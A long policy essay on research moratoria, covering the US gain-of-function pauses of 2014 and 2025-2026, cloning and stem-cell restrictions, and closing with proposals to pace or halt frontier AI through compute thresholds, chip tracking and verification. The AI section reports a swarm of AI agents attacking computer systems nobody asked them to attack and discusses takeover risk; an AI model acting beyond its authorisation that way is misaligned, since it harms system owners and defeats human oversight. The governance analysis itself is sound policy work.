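The official HHS text said the pause would end when "a robust and broad deliberative process" had resulted in a new policy. Officials expected this to take about a year, but it took 38 months. A risk assessment carried out in the meantime concluded that most projects would fall somewhere between clearly necessary and too dangerous. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and on 19 December HHS published its framework for potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight (P3CO), which ended the pause the same day. BioCentury's *Federal funding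 ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reported that the framework required an independent panel of experts to review the safety, benefits, risks and ethics of any proposal involving an enhanced pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and virulent. HHS could consider funding a proposal only after this review.

The pause produced a new instrument, a case-by-case review. The White House meant its guidance for every agency that funded such work, but the Congressional Research Service found that only HHS set up a review process in response. The framework also did not settle the dispute for long, since the government suspended such research again in 2025 and wrote a new policy in 2026.

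### Choosing the scope

A pause should stop the dangerous work and spare the research needed to assess the danger. Human cloning shows how hard this can be. In 1997 a Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The team had removed the nucleus from an egg cell and replaced it with the nucleus of a body cell, a technique called somatic-cell nuclear transfer. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked privately funded researchers to hold off as well. A federal ethics commission recommended a legal moratorium of three to five years, worded narrowly to protect other research, and several scientific societies adopted their own five-year moratoria.

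The next year a scientist announced that he would clone humans before Congress could prohibit it. Lawmakers responded with several bills, one of which would have made it a crime to create a human embryo by nuclear transfer for any purpose, including medical research not intended to produce a child. Drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against that bill, and opponents in the Senate blocked it with a filibuster. Some states and countries did pass restrictions, but scientists later developed techniques that the narrower or more clumsily drafted laws did not cover.

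Herzog and Parson argue that a broad moratorium stops valuable research, while a very specific one works only until somebody invents another method, and then becomes little more than a symbol and a bureaucratic burden. Drafters can reduce this problem by describing the outcome instead of the technique. For example, a rule against starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo would apply to any method of cloning without restricting research on cells.

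A rule about outcomes still needs somebody to interpret it. The 2014 funding pause depended on what officials could "reasonably" anticipate, and people still dispute whether it should have covered an NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. Spike proteins help a virus attach to its host, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Some people argue that the pause was meant for exactly this kind of experiment. Others reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. The NIH reportedly concluded that the pause did not cover the study. Drafters can't foresee every such case, but they can name the person who decides borderline ones and require that person to publish reasons.

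If the danger grows gradually with scale, drafters can use two limits. Parson and the physicist David Keith proposed this for solar geoengineering experiments. Work above a high limit would stop, authorised research below a much lower limit could proceed, and governments would decide how to treat work between the limits when they knew more. Two limits suit spraying particles into the atmosphere, where a small test is far less dangerous than a large one. They would help little with a contagious virus, because a single infected worker could start an outbreak.

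Drafters should also be wary of defining a pause's scope by researchers' intentions. A pause on any study "aimed at" a dangerous capability would force officials to guess at motives and could stop valuable research that has little to do with the danger.

### Who must obey

The 1974 committee could rely on peer pressure because the researchers knew each other and had a common interest in keeping regulators away. Herzog and Parson expect shared norms to be weaker where there are more researchers and they are less closely connected. A funding agency can act almost as quickly and has more leverage, but only over people who want its money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. In 2014 the government could only ask privately funded laboratories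 to join the pause.

Legislation can bind everyone, but it takes time, and Congress may fail to pass it, as it did with the cloning bills. It therefore makes sense to start with a voluntary or funding pause, and to seek legislation only if the pause has to last or if the laboratories it doesn't cover matter a great deal.

The people who have to obey a pause know the most about the work, so they should help write the rules, but they shouldn't be the only ones who decide when it ends. The influenza researchers who declared the 2012 pause also ended it, and many people concluded that a small circle of insiders had controlled the whole debate.

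### Giving the pause work to do

A moratorium only suspends an activity, so a promise to carry out a study or write guidelines is, strictly speaking, separate. It is still best to put both in the same document, along with the names of the people responsible, their budget and a deadline. The influenza researchers had a year of meetings but ended their pause before the risk assessment, the most important piece of work, was complete.

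The drafters should decide at the start what they want to learn, and check that people can learn it during the pause. In 1974 this was fairly simple, because the main question was how to keep microbes inside a laboratory. The 2014 review had a harder question, which was whether the benefits of each kind of experiment justified its risks. No study was likely to answer that in general, and a procedure for judging individual proposals was probably the best officials could have hoped for. If they had recognised this earlier, they might have started designing the procedure in the first year instead of waiting for the assessment.

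### Writing the exit

A pause that ends only on a set date can expire before the work is done, while one that ends only when a particular event occurs may never end. The second problem arose in American research on embryos and fetuses. In 1974 Congress imposed a four-month moratorium on federal funding while a commission studied the ethics. The health department lifted it in 1975, but under the new rules an Ethics Advisory Board had to review each proposal. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them. Without the board's review, no grants could be made, so the moratorium continued in practice until Congress replaced it with an outright prohibition in 1985.

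Drafters can guard against this by specifying what happens if the responsible body never acts. The 1991 agreement that suspended mining in Antarctica for fifty years has an unusual provision of this kind, which the United States requested. If the parties adopt an amendment to permit mining under agreed rules, and the amendment fails to come into force within three years, any country may withdraw and begin mining two years later. Countries that want to keep control over mining therefore have a reason to negotiate, since blocking the amendment could leave mining unregulated.

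A pause works better when its end depends on both a date and an event. The 2014 pause, for instance, could have barred new grants until an independent panel had published its assessment and a review process was running. If either was still missing after eighteen months, the head of the agency would have had to renew the pause for six months and publish the reasons. Whether a pause continues or lapses when nobody acts should depend on the hazard. It should continue for a possible pandemic virus, where a mistake may be irreversible, and lapse for something that a government can easily withdraw later.

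The exit condition should also state how strong the evidence has to be. A condition such as "until the research is safe" invites the argument about zero risk that frustrated Kawaoka. A drafter could instead require that the estimated chance of an escape be below a certain figure, or that laboratories meet a specified containment standard and pass an outside inspection. Such figures will be rough, and Herzog and Parson warn against too much confidence in quantitative risk assessment because lapses in safety practice and deliberate misuse are hard to quantify. But even a rough standard gives researchers something to work towards.

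### What restrictions cost

The best measurements of the losses from research restrictions come from stem cell research. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but extracting them usually destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing human embryonic stem cell lines but not on new ones. He did not restrict state or private funding. His policy was a lasting condition on funding, set for moral reasons, rather than a pause to study a danger.

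In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured how much research was building on 16 early papers on these cells by counting the later papers that cited them. They compared citations from American authors with citations from authors elsewhere, before and after the policy. Because other countries were catching up with the United States in many fields, American citations might have declined somewhat relative to others anyway. To allow for this, they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but was not affected by the policy. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

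As a hypothetical example, suppose the ratio of American to foreign citations fell to 50% of its earlier level in stem-cell research and to 90% in RNA interference. The estimated effect would be 0.50 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.56, meaning that American stem-cell research was 44% below the level expected without the policy.

American output was an estimated 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities lost about 33% of their expected output and later recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions lost about 46% and recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept this research physically separate from its federally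 funded work. Americans who wrote papers with foreign colleagues suffered a setback only in 2001.

The policy can explain little of the fall in 2001, because the president announced it in August and a project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues point to uncertainty around the 2000 election, after which the new administration held up grant applications, and they accept that uncertainty may have discouraged research for some time afterwards. If they are right, part of the decline happened because researchers didn't know what the rules would be, and a clearly written pause might avoid some of it.

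By contrast, a later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant overall effect. American researchers had contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. But only 42 of these papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so even a steep early fall would hardly show in the total. Together, the two studies suggest a sharp loss for a few years and then a recovery.

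Vakili and colleagues also found that the research became concentrated in states that paid for it, with California accounting for 30% of American publications. Almost 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors, mostly from countries with permissive rules. The creation of new cell lines, which the policy targeted, did decline somewhat in the United States. Specialists in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them a real opportunity in the field.

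These findings apply only partly to a pause on dangerous research. A halt that applied to everyone would probably reduce output more than the 2001 policy did, because researchers could not turn to other funders. Stem-cell scientists also had wealthy donors who hoped for cures, whereas few donors are likely to pay for making bird flu more contagious. Virologists who opposed the 2014 pause argued that students leave a stopped project for other work, and that a laboratory may then struggle to restart it. Citations also measure the quantity of research, so they are a poor guide to the harm done if a vaccine arrives two years late.

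Stem-cell research recovered partly because people moved the work to other states, funders and countries. That recovery is reassuring about the health of a field after a few lean years, but much less reassuring about safety. A virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory can cause the same pandemic as one that escapes at home, so a pause on risky virology that was equally easy to avoid would do little harm to research but protect hardly anyone.

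### The case for pausing together

Even so, one strong argument for a pause doesn't depend on how well anyone uses the time. A laboratory worried about its own experiments gains little by stopping alone, because it loses the discovery to a competitor whose experiments are just as dangerous. Each laboratory may therefore carry on while wishing that all of them would stop. Herzog and Parson describe this as a collective-action problem, which a moratorium can solve by giving everyone the same instruction at the same time. Supporters of a pause in AI development make a similar argument about competing companies and countries.

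Suppose ten laboratories are each considering a risky experiment. A laboratory that goes ahead gains 3, but its experiment imposes an expected loss of 1 on each of the ten, including itself.

| What happens | Result for a laboratory that goes ahead | Result for a laboratory that stops |
|---|---|---|
| All ten go ahead | 3 − 10 = −7 | – |
| One stops, nine go ahead | 3 − 9 = −6 | −9 |
| Four stop, six go ahead | 3 − 6 = −3 | −6 |
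| All ten stop | – | 0 |

Each laboratory is better off by 2 if it goes ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten go ahead, each ends up at −7, whereas each would be at 0 if they all stopped. The example leaves out the public, who bear most of the risk of a pandemic and would gain from the pause without giving up any discoveries.

In the recombinant DNA case, even researchers who doubted the danger joined the pause, and peer pressure was enough to maintain it. A funder can add to that pressure by withholding money from anyone who continues the research. This also keeps laboratories that pause from falling behind others that depend on the same funder.

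A pause may be worthwhile even if some laboratories stay out. In the table, four laboratories that stop together get −6 each, which is better than the −7 each would get if nobody stopped. Moratoria on nuclear tests have worked similarly. When Herzog and Parson wrote in 2016, the treaty banning all tests was not in force, but nearly every state with nuclear weapons was keeping to its own moratorium, and North Korea's tests had not led the others to resume. France resumed testing in 1995 but stopped again after international protests.

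The argument is weaker if the experiments move elsewhere. Suppose the six laboratories outside the pause take over some of the work the four have given up. The four are then better off than with no pause only if less than a quarter of their work moves. If nine of the ten laboratories stop, they are better off as long as less than two thirds of their work moves to the tenth.

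## Ending a pause: the US halt on gain-of-function research, 2025 to 2026

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which halted federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research until the government had a new policy for it. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that the White House science office and the national security adviser had 120 days to develop the policy with the funding agencies. The policy was therefore due in early September 2025, but it is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and research that the NIH had suspended under the order was still on hold in late November.

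The order combined a ban with a pause, and only the pause needed an exit condition. The order permanently banned such research in "countries of concern", including China, as the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported, but left room for useful work elsewhere under stricter oversight.

### How the NIH chose what to stop

In its *Implementation Update* two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told grant holders to check their own projects for it. It also rescinded its instructions for carrying out the government's 2024 policy on risky pathogen research, fourteen months before officials finished the replacement. On 18 June, NIH announced in a further notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), that it would terminate some projects and suspend others.

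NIH leaders then asked staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the agency's infectious-disease branch, for every project that might meet the definition. The NIH described what followed in a statement reprinted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIAID staff identified the projects, but then "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones were really dangerous and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

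Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organisation that works on tuberculosis and HIV, gives a more critical account. Citing the Washington Post, it reports that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. It puts the total at more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. It also mentions a letter in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension.

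The two accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ over whether the staff should have been judging the projects at all. The NIH's argument is reasonable, because the halt covered potential cases as well as confirmed ones. But this also means the NIH suspended many projects that nobody had found to be dangerous. A halt that broad is defensible for a few weeks while reviewers sort through the projects, but the NIH left it in place for more than a year.

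Tuberculosis research shows how ordinary work can fit the definition. Officials flagged 12 of the 22 awards under a clause about making a microbe resistant to treatment or harder to detect. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some were trying to weaken it. There is some reason for the clause, since a drug-resistant strain would be dangerous to anyone who caught it. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden epidemic that people fear from this kind of research.

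A year later the numbers had hardly changed. Reardon (2026) covered the July policy for the journal Science in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. According to her full article, available in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects were still on hold from 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. The holds on some of the others puzzled scientists because those projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly.

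### What the July policy prohibits

Under the policy of 20 July 2026, an experiment loses federal funding if it meets two tests together. The outcome test asks whether the experiment seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven results:

- making a biological agent more harmful (a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image molecules);
- disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
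- making it resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

Work meets the consequences test if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The US government defines these as substantial damage to a critical system such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system working properly and the loss of trade in an important farm commodity.

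The consequences test has to exclude a lot of ordinary research. Microbiologists routinely give bacteria a gene for antibiotic resistance so that they can pick out the cells they have altered. If the bacterium can cause disease and doctors use that antibiotic against it, the experiment fits the third outcome on the list. Only a judgement about the likely effect on society then separates it from prohibited research.

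Funding also depends on how likely an experiment is to produce one of the seven outcomes. Research that might produce one, which the policy calls "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive money after an outside review. By the policy's definition, an experiment has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy puts no numbers on "substantial" or "non-trivial", so two careful reviewers could easily classify the same experiment differently.

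The policy exempts purely computational work, including the use of software to design a new biological agent, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The drug researchers whose software suggested 40,000 toxic molecules would fall outside the policy both because they worked only on a computer and because their molecules were chemicals rather than biological agents.

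### From a scientist's signature to an audit

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the proposed research meets either definition. If it might, the scientist does an initial analysis of its risks and benefits with a review committee at the university or company. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. A designated official at the institution also certifies every application, under penalty of law.

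The funding agency checks these statements and can flag projects that the scientist missed. If the agency is seriously considering a flagged proposal, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. These go to the new government-wide review board, which has a target of 90 days to make its recommendation and should take no more than 30 days in an emergency or when national security is at stake. The agency still makes the funding decision.

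Oversight continues after the award. The local committee checks the project at least once a year, and the scientist must stop work if the risk rises. If the research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist has to halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

The policy also allows checks on people who declare that their work is harmless. Each year the board may randomly audit up to 25% of these negative attestations. A false statement can lead to the five-year loss of funding, as can a scientist's failure to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result.

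These rules probably weigh more heavily on universities than on individual scientists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board audits the full 25% and would overturn one in ten borderline attestations. A scientist who signs one borderline attestation has a 2.5% chance of an adverse finding. A university that submits 100 of them in a year has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of at least one. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's, so a cautious university has good reason to declare every doubtful project or discourage staff from proposing it. The university can't know in advance whether an honest mistake might bring only a mild penalty.

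### Wider coverage, less predictability

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the earlier rules as built around a limited list of pathogens. The seven outcomes closely match those in a 2012 federal policy, which applied only to research on fifteen named agents and toxins. The framework that ended the 2014 to 2017 pause had no such list, but it covered only a narrow class of enhanced pathogens.

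The new rule covers much more than either. *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, says the rule could apply to any biological agent. It can cover a crop fungus, a livestock virus or an unnamed microbe, and a laboratory can no longer avoid review by choosing an unlisted relative of a listed virus.

The drawback is that a laboratory can't find out in minutes whether the rules apply, as it could with a list. Its staff now have to predict what an experiment will do to a microbe and what the altered microbe could do to society. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that researchers often can't predict the result, which is why they do the experiment.

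This uncertainty matters more because the rule leads to a ban. A scientist wrongly caught by a function-based rule loses some months if the rule only triggers a review, but loses the project if it triggers a ban. The review board is meant to prevent such mistakes, but the policy is unclear about what the board can approve. The policy's main table makes potential dangerous gain-of-function research "permissible" after review. Yet under the definition of a risk mitigation plan, which every such project needs, the plan is not a way to allow dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. On a strict reading, the board could approve a project only once the scientist had redesigned it to remove the risk that sent it to the board.

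Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The text supports both worries. A lenient board could decide that hardly any experiment threatens society on the required scale, and a footnote directs reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to new medicines. A strict board could treat every non-trivial possibility as too dangerous. Lipsitch's criticism is hard to dismiss as a general dislike of regulation, because in 2024 he gave the previous policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than earlier guidance.

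Gronvall goes further and believes the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious disease. Outsiders can't easily establish the government's motives, but a chilling effect is plausible even without that intention, because the penalties are severe and the boundary is vague. Allen Segal, strategy chief of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), similarly told Reardon that the policy should not leave scientists more worried about the consequences of doing research than about its benefits to public health. The society had already written to the NIH in 2025, on behalf of 40 organisations, to say that the suspensions were weakening the country's ability to develop treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM, 2025).

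The government's case rests on who makes the decision. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, argued in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer assess the risks of their own projects. Self-review was a weakness of the older system, because an agency that wants a project to succeed has a motive to find it safe. NIH's *White House Releases New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences* (2026) stresses "independent, top-down assessments". The board also corrects a fault of the 2017 arrangements, under which only the health department set up a review process. But its independence is limited, because the funding agencies establish it and its members will include government officials as well as outside experts.

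The government also maintains that some experiments have risks so large that no likely benefit could justify them, and that the policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products. Most critics would probably accept the first claim for a few extreme experiments, but their complaint is about the far larger number of studies near the boundary. Their best evidence is the suspension of the tuberculosis and antibody projects. However, NIH leaders suspended those projects before the board existed, using a list that deliberately left out any judgement about which ones were dangerous, and the board might release most of them fairly quickly.

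### Research without federal money

The policy encourages, but does not require, companies that take no federal money to adopt equivalent checks. Under the policy, failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts, but this matters little to a company that never intends to apply.

Universities with federal life-science funding must evaluate all their life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work to their main federal funder each year. They don't have to stop privately funded gain-of-function work, so a university could comply with the policy while a foundation or company paid for an experiment that the government would refuse to support.

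If the prohibition pushes risky work towards private funders, officials should still see some of that shift in the annual reports. The public may not, because agencies will treat the details as confidential business information where appropriate. Companies outside the federal system will not report comparable figures, so the total amount of displaced work would remain unknown.

### The conditions for lifting the suspension

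The order's suspension of potential dangerous gain-of-function research remains in force until the new review mechanisms exist and agencies have issued guidance on how they will apply the policy.

The policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in its implementation section. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, uses the shorter deadline, which explains why CIDRAP reported that implementation would come in mid-November. The dates below count from 20 July. Counting from 28 July, when the White House released the policy, would make them eight days later.

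| Step | Deadline | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the independent review board | 18 October 2026 | No public announcement |
| Issue agency guidance, shorter deadline | 17 November 2026 | NIH guidance still pending on 24 November |
| Issue agency guidance, longer deadline | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Set up review committees at institutions | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

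In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The NIH was busy with related work at the time. On 13 November it issued instructions for a separate policy on screening DNA orders, and it was also rewriting its general biosafety rules, for which public comments had closed in October. The NIH appears not to have issued guidance on gain-of-function research by early December. An agency may not be entirely responsible for its own delay, since the Executive Office of the President has to clear every implementation plan.

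Lifting the suspension won't restart the research straight away either. According to the NIH notice, projects flagged as potentially dangerous will then go through the procedure in the policy. If the guidance arrived on the last permitted day, 16 January 2027, and the board took its full 90 days, a decision would come in mid-April, about 21 months after the suspensions became public in July 2025. This assumes that the university has its committee ready and the scientist can write the full assessment immediately.

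The conditions for ending the pause are clear enough that an outsider can tell whether officials have met them. But both depend on officials finishing paperwork, not on what anyone learns about the suspended projects. Scientists can do nothing to end the pause sooner. If an agency misses a deadline, the policy doesn't require it to publish its reasons or release any of the suspended research.

Continuing the pause by default makes little sense for an antibody study that uses no pathogen. The order could have let such projects resume sooner, for instance by giving a small panel 60 days to release any study that plainly failed the consequences test. NIAID staff had already tried a similar sorting in 2025, but Memoli told them to send the full list instead.

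## Making a pause checkable: the case of frontier AI

In 2025, the NIH could halt research by withholding its own grants, and it knew which laboratories held them. No government has that kind of control over frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time). Private companies in competing countries pay for the work, and most of it happens in data centres where an outsider can't tell what the computers are doing. Before a government could rely on a pause, someone would have to develop a way to check that everyone had stopped.

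### From pausing to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but AI companies carried on training.

In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost every economically relevant task. The prohibition would end once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). This condition has the weakness that frustrated the influenza researchers in 2012, because nobody has said who would declare a consensus or how safe superintelligence would have to be.

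The next appeal came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to work with other countries on new instruments, both technical and institutional, for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They left open when anyone should use these instruments.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his view because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked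 them to attack. He now wants to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability.

His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
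- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself.

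None of this is a moratorium, and Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the plan into five principles for American legislation and still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He softened this a little in December. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he would support a verifiable global pause that included China. His condition therefore depends partly on politics and partly on verification equipment that doesn't yet exist.

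The AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. The paper lists four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. In these rules, "compute" means processing power.

| Rule | What companies would have to do | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their compute to serve outside customers | That no compute goes into training or improving models |
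| Compute minimums | Spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on published safety research | How companies use their compute, and whether they publish the safety work |
| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research | Which models researchers use |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below, say, 1% a month | The risk itself, as independent assessors judge it |

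The second rule looks simple but needs careful design. Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, since most projects do some of both. The project would therefore require companies to publish the research done under their safety allocation. A company that used the allocation to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the gains with every competitor. But a company might respond by keeping its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make those experiments less relevant, so the project would start with a minimum allocation of about 5% and adjust the details before raising it. Companies would also have to stop training on customer data and buying AI-generated data, because otherwise the compute that served customers could help build the next model.

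The 1% figure is only an example. The project supposes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a risk limit could cut this to about 40% without losing the lead over China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The project concedes that this is an enormous risk to permit, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

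### How a compute-based halt would work

A halt that covered several countries would need more than auditors. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes such a halt, based on a 2025 proposal for an international agreement. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have written much of the literature on stopping AI development.

The halt begins with a compute threshold. States would prohibit any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue for counting operations because regulators can do it before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They cite 10²⁵ operations as an initial ceiling found in regulatory proposals, and 10²⁰ operations a second as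 a figure for the capacity of a chip cluster.

The limits on training runs and on clusters have to be consistent. A cluster running at its full speed of 10²⁰ operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. A cluster one hundredth that size would need about 116 days. States that left clusters of the larger size unmonitored would therefore have no effective limit on training.

A threshold can trigger requirements rather than a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals and recommends a threshold above which developers would face audits and strict oversight. Either kind of threshold requires the same ability to measure whether a developer has crossed it.

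A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and depend on a few suppliers of specialised memory and lithography machines. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and make sure they went only to monitored data centres.

Owners of more than a certain number of existing chips would then have to move them into the same data centres. Equipment there would check that nobody was using the chips for a prohibited training run, while still allowing inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. This makes it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to stop people using one.

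The last part is a limit on research. Some new methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and others let a developer spread one training run across many small clusters. States would restrict research on both, perhaps by keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might be noticed.

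Each state would also have to let its rivals verify all this. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

### Which parts exist

| Part of the halt | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | A quantity that regulators can count, which the EU's AI Act already uses | Agreement on how much compute is dangerous |
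| Tracking new chips | A concentrated supply chain | A full register, and location devices that owners can't switch off |
| Tracking existing chips | Large data centres that hold most of the world's AI computing power | A way to find smuggled chips and check military sites |
| Monitoring data centres | Prototypes and demonstrations | Equipment that can withstand tampering by a state |
| Research limits | A small pool of leading researchers | An agreed scope, and proof that no state has a secret programme |
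| Deleting a dangerous model | No reliable method | Proof that no copy survives |

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build limits into the chips, such as a cap on operations or a licence that has to be renewed, but concede that such hardware isn't ready for use.

With hardly any new technology, states could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the power was disconnected. This crude option would be extremely expensive because it would also stop the useful work of existing models. The missing monitoring equipment would mainly make a halt affordable by letting the chips keep serving customers. Neither method can deal with hidden chips.

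A pause in a single country is much closer to being checkable than an international one. The AI Futures Project believes the United States could order its companies to pause now with little setup time, relying on auditors inside the companies, protected whistleblowers and harsh penalties. That seems plausible, because an American company can't easily hide a large training run from its own staff. The same auditors would offer far less assurance abroad, because a foreign government can tamper with equipment, control the site and punish anyone who talks.

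Penalties are as necessary as access. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can report that it broke a promise, but they can't force the company to keep it.

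### How governments could lose the option

Barnett mainly argues that governments that don't want a halt today should still keep the ability to impose one, because they could lose that ability without deciding to. He lists fifteen ways this might happen and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse.

He regards some political obstacles as reversible. A state that refuses inspections could later accept them, and the influence of AI companies could decline. The spread of chips, especially to small buyers or through smuggling, would be difficult to reverse, as would society's dependence on ever-better AI. He considers it almost impossible to undo discoveries that make training more efficient, or to recover a dangerous model after its release.

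Even an unreleased model would be a lasting problem, because a government might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a directly harmful one. He assumes that no current model could do this, so his halt allows people to keep using existing models. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development gives some reason to doubt that assumption. If today's models are already good enough at AI research, a limit on training would come too late to be enough on its own, and governments would also have to monitor inference, which runs on far smaller clusters.

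To keep the option open, Barnett recommends that governments find out where chips are, require location devices in new ones, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He would use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep chip manufacturing concentrated. He also wants funding for monitoring technology, compulsory reporting by AI companies, and information sharing between the United States and China.

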